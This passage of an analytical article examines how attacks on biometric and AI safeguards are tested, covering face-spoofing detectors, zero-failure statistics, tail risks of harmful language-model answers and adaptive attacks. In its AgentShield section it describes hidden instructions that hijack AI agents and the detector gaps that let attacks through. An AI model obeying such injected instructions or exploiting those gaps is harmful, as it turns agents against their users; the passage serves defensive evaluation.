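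Results on two datasets show what current detectors can do. SiW-Mv2 has 14 types of attack, including masks, makeup, glasses, printed photos and replayed videos. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) adapts a general-purpose image model to this dataset and reports the half total error rate, which is the mean of the APCER and the BPCER. WMCA has seven types of attack in 1,679 videos of 72 people. *FMA-Net* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a detector that combines colour, depth and infrared images, and reports a similar average of the two errors. The table compares both results with those the same papers give for other detectors.

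| Dataset | Detector | Mean error | Standard deviation | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiW-Mv2 | Yusuf and colleagues | 3.36% | 4.28% | 0.19% (seven types) | 12.49% (makeup that hides identity) |
| SiW-Mv2 | MD-FAS | 9.40% | 8.80% | 0.00% (transparent mask) | 29.50% (glasses) |
| WMCA | Gao and colleagues | 1.21% | 2.03% | 0.00% (fake head, print) | 5.42% (glasses) |
| WMCA | CPL-CLIP | 2.17% | 4.93% | 0.00% (four types) | 13.28% (glasses) |
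| WMCA | MC-PixBiS | 10.54% | 18.14% | 0.10% (print) | 49.70% (flexible mask) |

In four of the five rows, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, which happens when a detector handles most types of fake almost perfectly and does badly on a few. The detector that Yusuf and colleagues built had an error of 0.19 percent on seven types, but 9.22 percent on replayed videos and 11.57 percent on novelty glasses. Several other detectors in their comparison also repeatedly had an error of 0.19 percent, so that figure probably comes from misjudged live faces, with no fakes accepted.

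An attacker who can choose the species will choose one from the right-hand column, so the mean understates the risk, as a false accept rate does. The MC-PixBiS detector had an error of 1.8 percent on species in its training data. When the researchers withheld flexible masks from training, its error on those masks was 49.7 percent, about the same as random guessing.

A lower mean error doesn't guarantee a lower error on every species of fake either. MD-FAS, a method from 2022, had almost three times the new detector's mean error on SiW-Mv2, but on makeup that hides identity, its error was 1.3 percent and the new detector's was 12.49 percent.

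A detector trained without any silicone masks had an error of 0.19 percent on them, which is still good evidence that it learned something more general than the look of particular materials. But a type of fake withheld from training differs from an unknown one in several ways. Someone has already imagined, made and photographed it. The training data still includes similar fakes, which for silicone masks were half masks, transparent masks and mannequins. And the researchers know the whole list of fakes while they design the detector, so they can drop ideas that do badly on it.

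Testers can use supposedly unseen data even in choosing which version of a detector to test. Yusuf and colleagues chose among saved versions of their detector by the error on labelled development examples from the target dataset, though they did not train on those examples. They describe this rule for their tests across datasets and give no separate rule for their leave-one-out tests. An engineer facing a species of fake that nobody has seen has no labelled examples of it to guide this choice.

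New cameras and new lighting cause errors as well. When the same researchers trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth, CelebA-Spoof, the error was 10.74 percent. *CPG-PAD* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also lists sensors, lighting and attack materials as reasons detectors still struggle outside their training data. A leave-one-out test within one dataset mostly changes only the attack materials.

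A failure in leave-one-out testing is therefore more informative than a success. A detector that misses flexible masks after training on six other types of fake will very likely miss some future type too. If a detector catches every withheld type, those types may only have been variations of the ones it was trained on.

### Nylon masks

A fake that appears after a detector is built tests it more fairly. For *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025), Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues bought 28 stretchable nylon masks, each printed with a face, from an Etsy seller. People and mannequins wore them, some on the face and some on the back of the head. The researchers recorded 51,218 attack images and 3,760 images of 100 real people, then ran five existing detectors on them without retraining.

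They report the detection equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes and rejects live people equally often. When people wore the masks on their faces, the best detector had an error rate of 1.95 percent and the worst 17.41 percent. With the masks on the backs of people's heads, the rates ranged from 4.43 to 28.40 percent.

So a new kind of fake is not necessarily dangerous. The best detectors performed quite well on nylon, perhaps because most of the training runs included a dataset with paper and silicone masks. But a buyer could not have known in advance which detector to choose. The detector that did best on masks worn on the face came third on masks worn on the back of the head. The weakest detector's error also varied widely with its training datasets, averaging 17.41 percent over four versions with a standard deviation of 20.82 points.

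The experiment's equal error rate uses a threshold chosen using the test images, so a product with a threshold fixed beforehand could do worse. The researchers also tested only detectors of fakes, so we don't know how often a face matcher would have mistaken the wearer for the person whose face was printed on the mask.

### The Ghost Attack

Pepper's ghost is a 19th-century stage illusion in which a transparent surface reflects a picture that the audience cannot see directly, so that a pale figure seems to float among the actors. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, used the same effect to lay one person's face over another's before the light reached the camera. They list 12 earlier datasets of fake faces, one of which covers 148,169 people. These contain prints, replayed videos, masks and makeup, but no reflected faces, even though the illusion was well over a century old and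 researchers had already tried projecting light directly onto a face.

The experiment used pictures of 100 people from an older research collection. The researchers displayed each picture on a screen, added the reflection of a second person's face, and filmed the result with the reflection at strengths from zero to full, which gave them 8,482 frames. They tested five face matchers, three fake detectors and four morph detectors. A morph is a picture blended from two faces so that it matches both people, and a morph detector looks for traces of the blending.

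The matchers ran at two thresholds, meant to accept 5 percent and 1 percent of ordinary impostors. The next table gives the share of frames that each one accepted as the person in the reflection and as a third person whose face was not in the picture.

| Matcher | Reflected person, 5% threshold | Third person, 5% threshold | Reflected person, 1% threshold | Third person, 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
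| MagFace | 0.47% | 0.08% | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 0.00% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 0.00% | 7.26% | 0.00% |
| VGG-Face | 6.07% | 20.35% | 2.84% | 0.38% |
| ArcFace | 6.73% | 25.34% | 0.00% | 13.46% |

The paper's headline figure is an IAPAR of up to 32.75 percent, for ArcFace at the looser threshold. Most of those frames matched the third person. Such matches could help an attacker who will accept anybody's account, somewhat as a wolf does, but not one who has chosen a victim. Against a chosen victim, the best result at the looser threshold was 9.3 percent, less than twice what an ordinary impostor should achieve. At the stricter threshold, it was 7.26 percent, about seven times the ordinary rate for that threshold.

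An attacker in front of a camera gets more than one frame, so Fitzsimmons and Czajka also counted a video as a breach if the matcher accepted at least one of its frames. At the stricter threshold, between 2 and 81 of the 100 videos were breaches, depending on the matcher. ArcFace, which never accepted a frame as the reflected person at that threshold, had 81. MagFace resisted best, but it also rejected the right person in almost 15 percent of comparisons that involved no attack.

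Both thresholds are loose by commercial standards. For several levels of certification, the FIDO Alliance asks makers to document a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower, which is a hundred times stricter than the 1 percent threshold. Nobody has reported how well the Ghost Attack works at that rate, and Fitzsimmons and Czajka think a stricter setting might need a stronger reflection than their equipment could produce.

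With no reflection, the three detectors of fakes already passed between 89.75 and 95 percent of the frames as live people. The paper treats these frames as live faces, but they were pictures on a screen, which is one of the oldest presentation attacks. The detectors were therefore failing before the reflection was added. With the reflection at full strength, they passed between 79.5 and 94.5 percent of the attack frames, and two of the three passed slightly fewer frames as the reflection grew stronger. The experiment can't show how often a detector that reliably caught screens would miss a reflection over a living face. The researchers argue that using human subjects would not change their main conclusions, but this seems doubtful for the detectors of fakes.

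The morph detectors provide better evidence that a new kind of attack can get through where an old one fails. At a threshold meant to flag 3 percent of genuine pictures, they missed between 16 and 61 percent of the ghost attack frames. The researchers also tried 100 ordinary digital morphs for comparison. Two of the detectors caught every digital morph but missed 20 and 50 percent of the ghosts, a weakness that a test on known fakes would have hidden. The other two did poorly even on digital morphs, which they had been trained to detect. One missed 40 percent of them and the other missed them all.

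The paper describes the attack as defeating all three kinds of component at once, but its results mostly cover each kind separately. It is therefore unclear how often the same frame would get past a matcher, a fake detector and a morph detector in one complete system. The matchers were open-source models, and the researchers had trained the four morph detectors and two of the three fake detectors themselves. They also used no camera with a dedicated depth sensor. A phone that measures the shape of the face with infrared light might be unaffected by a flat reflection, but that would need to be tested.

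Fitzsimmons and Czajka offer their images to other researchers, who can now train detectors on reflected faces or leave them out of training in leave-one-out tests. That should make this attack harder, but the tests will still cover only attacks that somebody has already thought of.

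## What a test without failures shows

When every attack in a test fails, as in the test behind iProov's "0% attack success rate", the true success rate may still be above zero. How much higher it could be depends on how many attempts the testers made and how they chose them.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every attempt on a system succeeds with the same probability p, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians usually look for the value at which the test would have had only a 5 percent chance of coming out clean:

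(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent attempts, the 95 percent upper bound on its probability of failure per attempt is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is about 5 percent after 60 attempts and 0.1 percent after 3,000.

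A tester can also use the formula to plan a test. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) gives it as N = ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − p), where c is the confidence the tester wants and N is the number of clean trials needed. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below 0.2 percent takes about 1,500 clean trials. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000,000 takes about 3 million. If one of those trials fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total to support the same claim.

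The 95 percent means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test of that size would finish without a failure less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

The calculation also assumes that the testers finalized the system before testing it. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues study software that estimates a customer's age from their face, so that self-checkouts can refuse to sell restricted goods to minors. They set the age threshold after the test, just above the highest estimate for anyone under 18, which guarantees that no minor in the test passes as an adult. They concede that this can make the software look more reliable than it is, and treat the formula only as a rule of thumb. A company that fixes each failure it finds and then reports no failures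 on the same attacks has much the same problem.

### How much the prior decides

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the test. Under that assumption, the chance that the next trial fails after n trials without a failure is 1/(n + 2). For 1,000 clean trials this is about 0.1 percent, a third of the 0.3 percent from the rule of three. Laplace's figure is lower because it is an average over all the values p might have, while the rule of three gives a pessimistic limit. A 95 percent limit calculated from Laplace's assumption is also almost exactly 3/n.

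Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply Laplace's rule to companies' use of their past record as evidence that their next product will be reliable. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product n times out of n, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight therefore give only a 90 percent chance.

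Laplace's starting assumption is a choice, and other choices can give very different answers. Suppose two engineers both think there is a 50 percent chance that no attack of a certain kind works. The first believes that if such attacks do work, their success rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. After 1,000 clean trials, this engineer is 99.9 percent sure that none works, because a substantial weakness would almost certainly have caused a failure by then. The second believes that if the attacks work, they succeed about once in a million tries. A weakness that small would nearly always go undetected in 1,000 trials, so this engineer's confidence rises only to 50.02 percent. The second engineer's assumption is hard to dismiss when a learned system is tested on random inputs, because the inputs that cause failure may be a tiny fraction of the total.

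Littlewood and Strigini make the same point with running time. Their formula for the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a

where a and b describe what the observer believed beforehand. For an observer who starts out completely ignorant, the formula reduces to t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance of a failure within the next thousand. Suppose instead that the observer wants an even chance of a million clean hours but will test for only a thousand. With a = 1, the formula requires b to be 999,000 hours, so the observer must already believe almost the whole claim before the test begins.

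### One clean result, several sample sizes

AI agents are language models that act for a user by calling tools such as email or bank transfers. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the agent may obey them. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tries to detect this by adding fake tools and fake passwords that no legitimate task would need, and by checking values such as account numbers and email addresses against lists of approved ones. It raises an alarm when an agent uses one of the fakes or a value that is not on the lists.

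Rassul and Rashid wrote 48 attacks to evade these defences, some of them assuming full knowledge of how the detector works. They ran each attack three times in each of three languages on four models, which makes 1,728 runs, though the rows of their results table add up to 1,722. On the two openly available models, 7 attacks took over the agent without raising an alarm. The researchers report no evasions in 1,728 attempts on commercial models, but that total covers all four models. The two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, account for 858 runs. GPT-4o-mini followed the attacker's instructions in 43 of them, and the detector caught all 43. By the researchers' count, no attack succeeded on GPT-5-mini.

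The rule of three gives a different bound for each number that someone might take as the sample.

| What counts as one trial | Trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every run, as in the claim about 1,728 attempts | 1,728 | 0.17% |
| Every run on the two commercial models | 858 | 0.35% |
| Every distinct attack | 48 | 6% |
| Every successful attack on GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 7% |

The results do not support the bound of 0.17 percent, because the 1,728 runs include the 7 evasions. The other three rows give bounds on different rates. The bound from 858 runs is for how often an attempt both takes over the agent and escapes notice, so attacks that the models themselves refused count in the detector's favor. The bound from 43 is for how often the detector misses an attack that has succeeded, which is what a buyer of the detector would want to know. The bound from 48 is for the share of new attack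 ideas that would evade detection, if other people's ideas resembled these.

The figure for 858 runs also assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful when each attack is repeated. If the detector catches an attack once, it will probably catch it the next time too. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per attack and ρ measures how closely their outcomes agree, from 0 for unrelated outcomes to 1 for identical ones. GPT-4o-mini had 429 runs, about nine per attack. With ρ at 0, 0.5 and 1, these count as 429, 86 and 48 independent trials, which give bounds of 0.7, 3.5 and 6 percent. A test without failures can't show which value of ρ is right, because ρ would have to be estimated from how failures cluster.

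The 43 successful attacks may not be independent either. Each attack was run at most nine times on that model, so the 43 could have come from as few as five distinct attacks, and five trials without a failure would give an upper limit of 45 percent. The same caution applies to false alarms. Rassul and Rashid found no false alarms in 485 runs and give an upper limit of 0.79 percent, but those runs were 97 ordinary tasks repeated five times. Counting each task once raises the limit to about 3 percent.

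Biometric tests have a subtler version of this problem. A face matcher can quickly compare every pair of stored photographs, and 2,500 people form more than 3.1 million pairs. If none of the pairs matched, the tester might claim a false accept rate below one in a million. However, each person appears in 2,499 of those pairs, so the test has only 2,500 trials as evidence of how common it is for one person's face to match many others. If one person in 2,000 had such a face, the sample would have a 29 percent chance of missing every such person.

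A second assumption is that inputs in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. In AgentShield, the bound from one set of attacks did not hold for another, even though the model and the detector were the same. The 7 percent bound came from attacks designed to evade the detector. In an earlier test with standard attacks, which did not target the detector, GPT-4o-mini obeyed the attacker 129 times and the detector missed 12 of these, or 9.3 percent.

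The 7 evasions on the open models came from two gaps. Llama 3.3 sometimes wrote bank account numbers with extra spaces, which defeated a check for exact matches, and DeepSeek-V3 put stolen passwords into a field that the detector did not monitor. Because both gaps were in the detector, they were presumably also there during the clean runs on the commercial models, which did not produce the outputs that would have exposed them. Rassul and Rashid also acknowledge that an attack which uses only approved tools and approved recipients, such as an email to an existing contact, would get past every layer. Real attackers can look for such gaps, and rerunning the original 48 attacks, however many times, cannot establish an upper limit on their success rate.

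Finally, the calculation assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only a share s of failures, a clean test limits only the product of s and p, so the upper limit on p rises from 3/n to 3/(ns). It doubles if half the failures go unnoticed. In the AgentShield tests, it is unclear even what counts as a successful attack. Rassul and Rashid count GPT-5-mini as having resisted all the adaptive attacks, although it set off the fake-tool trap 52 times during them. They also count 125 successful attacks on this model in their main test but none in a comparison with another defence.

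### Behaviours seen only once

A test that finds no failures can provide more information than just the number of trials. If the last thousand inputs all produced behavior the system had shown many times before, there is probably less left to discover than if every tenth input produced new behavior. Marcel Böhme, a software researcher, has turned this intuition into a method for fuzzing, in which one program generates many inputs for another and checks for crashes and other errors.

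In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer is part of a security certification for medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain. Individual security researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

His proposal borrows from ecology. Biologists who collect insects in a rainforest never catch every species, but they can estimate how many they have missed from how many they caught only once. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats each input as an insect and the behaviour it causes, such as the path it takes through the program's code, as its species. The basic tool is an estimate named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If n inputs have produced f₁ behaviours that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next input will show a new behaviour is about

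f₁/n

To see why, suppose we set aside one of the n inputs. The others will have already shown its behaviour unless that behaviour occurred exactly once. If we do this for every input in turn, we find a behaviour the others hadn't shown f₁ times out of n.

Suppose a fuzzer has run 10,000 inputs and triggered 120 behaviours, 25 of them exactly once and 10 exactly twice. The estimated chance that the next input triggers a new behaviour is 25/10,000, or 0.25 percent. A related formula estimates the number of behaviours still unseen as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of behaviours seen exactly once and exactly twice. This gives 625/20, or about 31. Böhme's extrapolation formulas then predict that another 10,000 inputs would reveal about 17 of these and lower the chance of a new behaviour on the next input to roughly 0.11 percent. A tester can use these estimates to decide whether another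 week of fuzzing is worthwhile.

If each kind of error counts as a separate behaviour and none has appeared, the next input can reveal an error only by producing a new behaviour. Böhme therefore treats f₁/n as an upper bound on the chance of an error. In the example, the rule of three gives a much smaller upper bound, 0.03 percent, for the same 10,000 inputs. Good-Turing also measures how much of the program's behaviour the test has yet to reach. However, f₁/n is an estimate without a confidence level. If no behaviour occurred exactly once, the formula gives zero, but this does not prove that nothing new can happen.

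Böhme tested the method on six open-source programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing and found that the estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as the test went on. The trial was fairly demanding because the fuzzer used earlier results to choose later inputs, which violates the method's assumption of independent sampling.

The computer scientist John Rushby objected in 1992 to any extrapolation of this kind. He argued that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical loads because its response changes smoothly between them, whereas software can behave correctly on one input and fail on a neighbouring one. Böhme replies that modern estimators do not require such smoothness, and that typical programs do not resemble the contrived examples in which a disastrous branch is extremely unlikely to run. This reply works for estimating whether the next random input will cause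 a failure, but it does not help against an attacker who is deliberately searching for that branch.

The guarantee covers only inputs that the test generator would produce. In Böhme's example of a client who requires a risk below 10⁻⁸, the risk is the probability that the fuzzer will find a vulnerability with its next input. A different generator would have a different probability, just as the random forest for faces accepted random feature lists far more often than random pictures. The guarantee also excludes errors that the fuzzer cannot detect. Böhme mentions attacks that give a user excessive privileges, which a fuzzer may trigger without a visible crash.

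### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers ran into the limits of failure-free testing decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that an airliner meets the requirement would take three billion hours of testing without a catastrophic failure.

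In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gave the test time for a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a whole ten-hour flight. If a system only just met that target, testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

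Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether fixing bugs along the way would help. Engineers can record how the failure rate falls with each repair and extrapolate to the rate they want. For one program in an earlier experiment, this extrapolation meant removing 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. They explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

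Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which matters for learned systems. Testing becomes feasible if a system receives inputs rarely in use but testers can run them quickly. Testing to their target takes over a million years at ten inputs per second, but only 1.3 years if the system receives one input per day and each test takes a tenth of a second. A face scanner that unlocks a phone a few dozen times a day is closer to the once-a-day system than to a flight computer, and its makers can run the software on many machines at once. They may well be able to run three million trials, but finding three million independent and representative people is harder.

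Other evidence can supplement a test. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the record of similar products, careful development methods and formal proofs each add some confidence, but together still fall far short of the levels required. They don't claim that such reliability is impossible. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but the evidence came from long use of many copies, after people had begun to depend on them.

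Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that the argument still held. Cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible, which shifted the doubt to questions such as whether the test equipment could be trusted and whether the check for correct answers caught every error. They also rejected a common reading of their earlier work, that no one can ever support a claim stronger than 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

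These arguments concern accidental failures, such as those during a storm, when no one is choosing the sensor readings to make the software fail. Even three billion hours of ordinary use without a failure would not establish that a safeguard has the same failure rate under attack.

### Forecasting the rare answers of language models

The rule of three treats all clean trials alike, although some may have come much closer to failure than others. Testers can measure this in language models, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. A question that the model refused once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer when asked again.

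Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, which looked safest, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a model that receives a million queries a day will produce one harmful answer a day on average.

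Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so the researchers use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, then sample from this altered version. To correct for the change, they weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the altered model's probability. If the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered version gives it once in 10, each occurrence counts as 1/1,000, and the average comes out at the correct 1 in 10,000. The researchers report that they can estimate probabilities of this size from 500 samples, and that the method generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model.

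Each estimate applies to one exact wording, and innocuous rewording can change it enormously. Phi-4 had an estimated 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. The worst of 25 paraphrases raised that to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The lower figure is too small to check by brute-force sampling, but the direction of the change is plausible, since the researchers found that paraphrases with high estimates produced harmful answers after fewer samples.

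A developer could predict failures on new questions before any had occurred by using the method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how the worst case grows with the number of questions. The method first estimates the probability of a harmful answer to each question in a small test. It then fits a line to the ten highest values, on a scale where theory predicts that the extremes will follow a straight line, and extends it to larger numbers of questions. For example, if the worst question in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The method predicts that it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in questions, so the probability would be about 0.2 percent for the worst question in 10,000 and 1.7 percent for the worst in 100,000.

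The researchers tested this on questions about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for this kind of forecast, 72 percent were within a factor of ten, and 34 percent were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method was still clearly better than a simpler one that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, whose forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time.

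Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller trial that counted any answer containing a key term, the forecasts were right in 75 percent of cases about whether the worst question would elicit such an answer more than half the time. The largest extrapolation in the study was a factor of 1,000, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue but have not tested it at that scale.

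Angell and colleagues combine their estimates with a similar forecast and report accurate predictions for unseen questions. They used 309 questions in 25 paraphrases each and split this data at random into a test set and a deployment set. Most of the "unseen" questions were therefore probably rewordings of questions in the test set, so the result is weaker evidence about questions on new subjects. Their method also needs access to the model's parameters and uses another model to judge which answers are harmful, so the estimate omits any harm the judging model misses.

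Both groups assume that future questions will come from the same source as the test questions. That may be reasonable for a developer who samples last month's traffic to forecast next month's. Jones and colleagues explicitly exclude people who adapt their questions to the model's answers, which people trying to break a safeguard normally do.

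## What happened when attackers adapted to learned defences

A developer can test a defence by counting how many known attacks get through, but attackers will not limit themselves to those. Researchers call an attack adaptive when someone who knows how a defence works designs the attack specifically for it. Since 2017, several teams with some members in common have tried adaptive attacks on learned defences that had done well against known attacks, and nearly all of the defences failed.

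### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

The attack success rate, ASR, is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed in a test. A fixed test measures

ASR(a₀, d)

for a defence d and a set of attacks a₀ that people chose without that defence in mind. An adaptive test looks for

largest ASR(a, d), over all attacks a within the attacker's reach

The fixed-test rate cannot be higher than this maximum and may be far lower, just as a false accept rate may be far below the wolf attack probability. Developers can also see a₀ during development. If they train the defence on those attacks, ASR(a₀, d) falls even when the maximum does not change.

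A claim that nobody can get past a defence is about the highest success rate any attacker could achieve, so the adaptive test is the relevant one. But it gives only a lower bound on that rate, so a low success rate in the test could mean either that the defence is strong or that the testers searched badly for attacks.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested a network that another team had trained to put adversarial examples into an extra category of their own. An adversarial example is an input, here a picture, that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would see nothing odd. On handwritten digits, the network caught 98.5 percent of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner made without taking the extra category into account. When they used the same method but took the extra category into account,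 the attack succeeded every time, and the alterations had to be only about 10 percent larger on average.

### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Carlini and Wagner tested that detector and nine others, all from the first seven papers to propose detecting adversarial examples, and got past all ten. Five provided no extra protection against an attacker who knew everything about them, three provided a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. Keeping a detector's details secret did not protect it either, because an attacker could build adversarial examples against a similar detector and reuse them.

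A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed to withstand a fully informed attacker, except two with mathematical proofs. Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's answer. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient missing, random or otherwise useless. The usual attacks then failed to find images that fooled the classifier, but such images still existed. With better estimates of the gradient, the researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

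Their paper also lists signs that a test has failed to find attacks that exist. For example, an attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, since they could replace it with another picture. If a test reports less than 100 percent success then, the attack is flawed, and the result is not evidence that the defence works. Another sign is that random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none.

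The other two defences used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted the claims made by the developers of the better-known version, although it classified only 47 percent of the altered pictures correctly on a standard set of small colour photographs. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training continues to withstand adaptive tests. But it works poorly for large models, protects only against the kinds of alteration used in training, and makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures.

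After these results, researchers who proposed defences began to run adaptive attacks themselves. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues tested 13 recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test by their own developers. All 13 were much weaker than those tests had suggested, and most added no protection. The developers of 12 agreed that the new attacks worked, and the developers of the other did not reply.

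The new attacks needed no new techniques. Many developers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without working out how to adapt it. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single method would have broken all 13 defences, and concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. Readers therefore learn little from a report of an adaptive test unless they know how hard the testers tried and whether they designed the attack for that defence.

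### Go programs that beat champions and lose to amateurs' tricks

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a highly capable system would still have such weaknesses. They chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It plays far better than any human, and it learned by playing against itself, so it trained against an opponent that was trying to win.

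Researchers trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. It could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters. Trained with less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, it won more than 97 percent of games against a version that searched far enough ahead to be superhuman. It still won 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The attacking program itself lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into a position where the attacker could capture a large ring of KataGo's stones. The same trick worked on other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn to use it unaided.

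This was the second weakness they had found. An earlier attacker had tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon, at least when it did not search ahead. The researchers blocked that trick with a fixed rule and trained an attacker again, which led to the attack on rings of stones. They had known beforehand that KataGo must have some weakness, because nobody can compute perfect play in so complex a game, but they could not know whether anyone would find it with reasonable effort.

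KataGo's developer responded to the attack by adding positions from it to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others. The original attacker never beat the repaired program. After the attacker was trained further, using 8 percent as much computing as the defence, it won 92 percent of games with a slight variation of its old method. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness and won 91 percent of games when KataGo searched a moderate number of moves ahead. The developer then added examples of the newer attacks to the training, and another attacker beat the updated program in 56 percent of games, even when KataGo searched very deeply.

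For their next repair, the researchers alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. They then trained a new attacker without exposing it to the intermediate versions. It needed less than 5 percent of the computing used for the defended program and won 81 percent of games at a moderate search depth. A third attempt, which replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, did not remove the weakness either.

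After nine rounds of repairs, the program was harder to beat than the original when it searched deeply, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on attacks may narrow the range of those that work. But most of the successful attacks were versions of the same trick with rings of stones. A novice who has had that trick explained can recognise it in a new shape, whereas KataGo learned to handle the shapes in its training and remained vulnerable to others.

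### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study of this kind. It appeared in October 2025 and was published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. It covers defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, the kind of hidden instructions used in the AgentShield tests. Nasr and colleagues complained that developers of these defences had forgotten the lessons from image classifiers and gone back to testing on fixed lists of old attacks.

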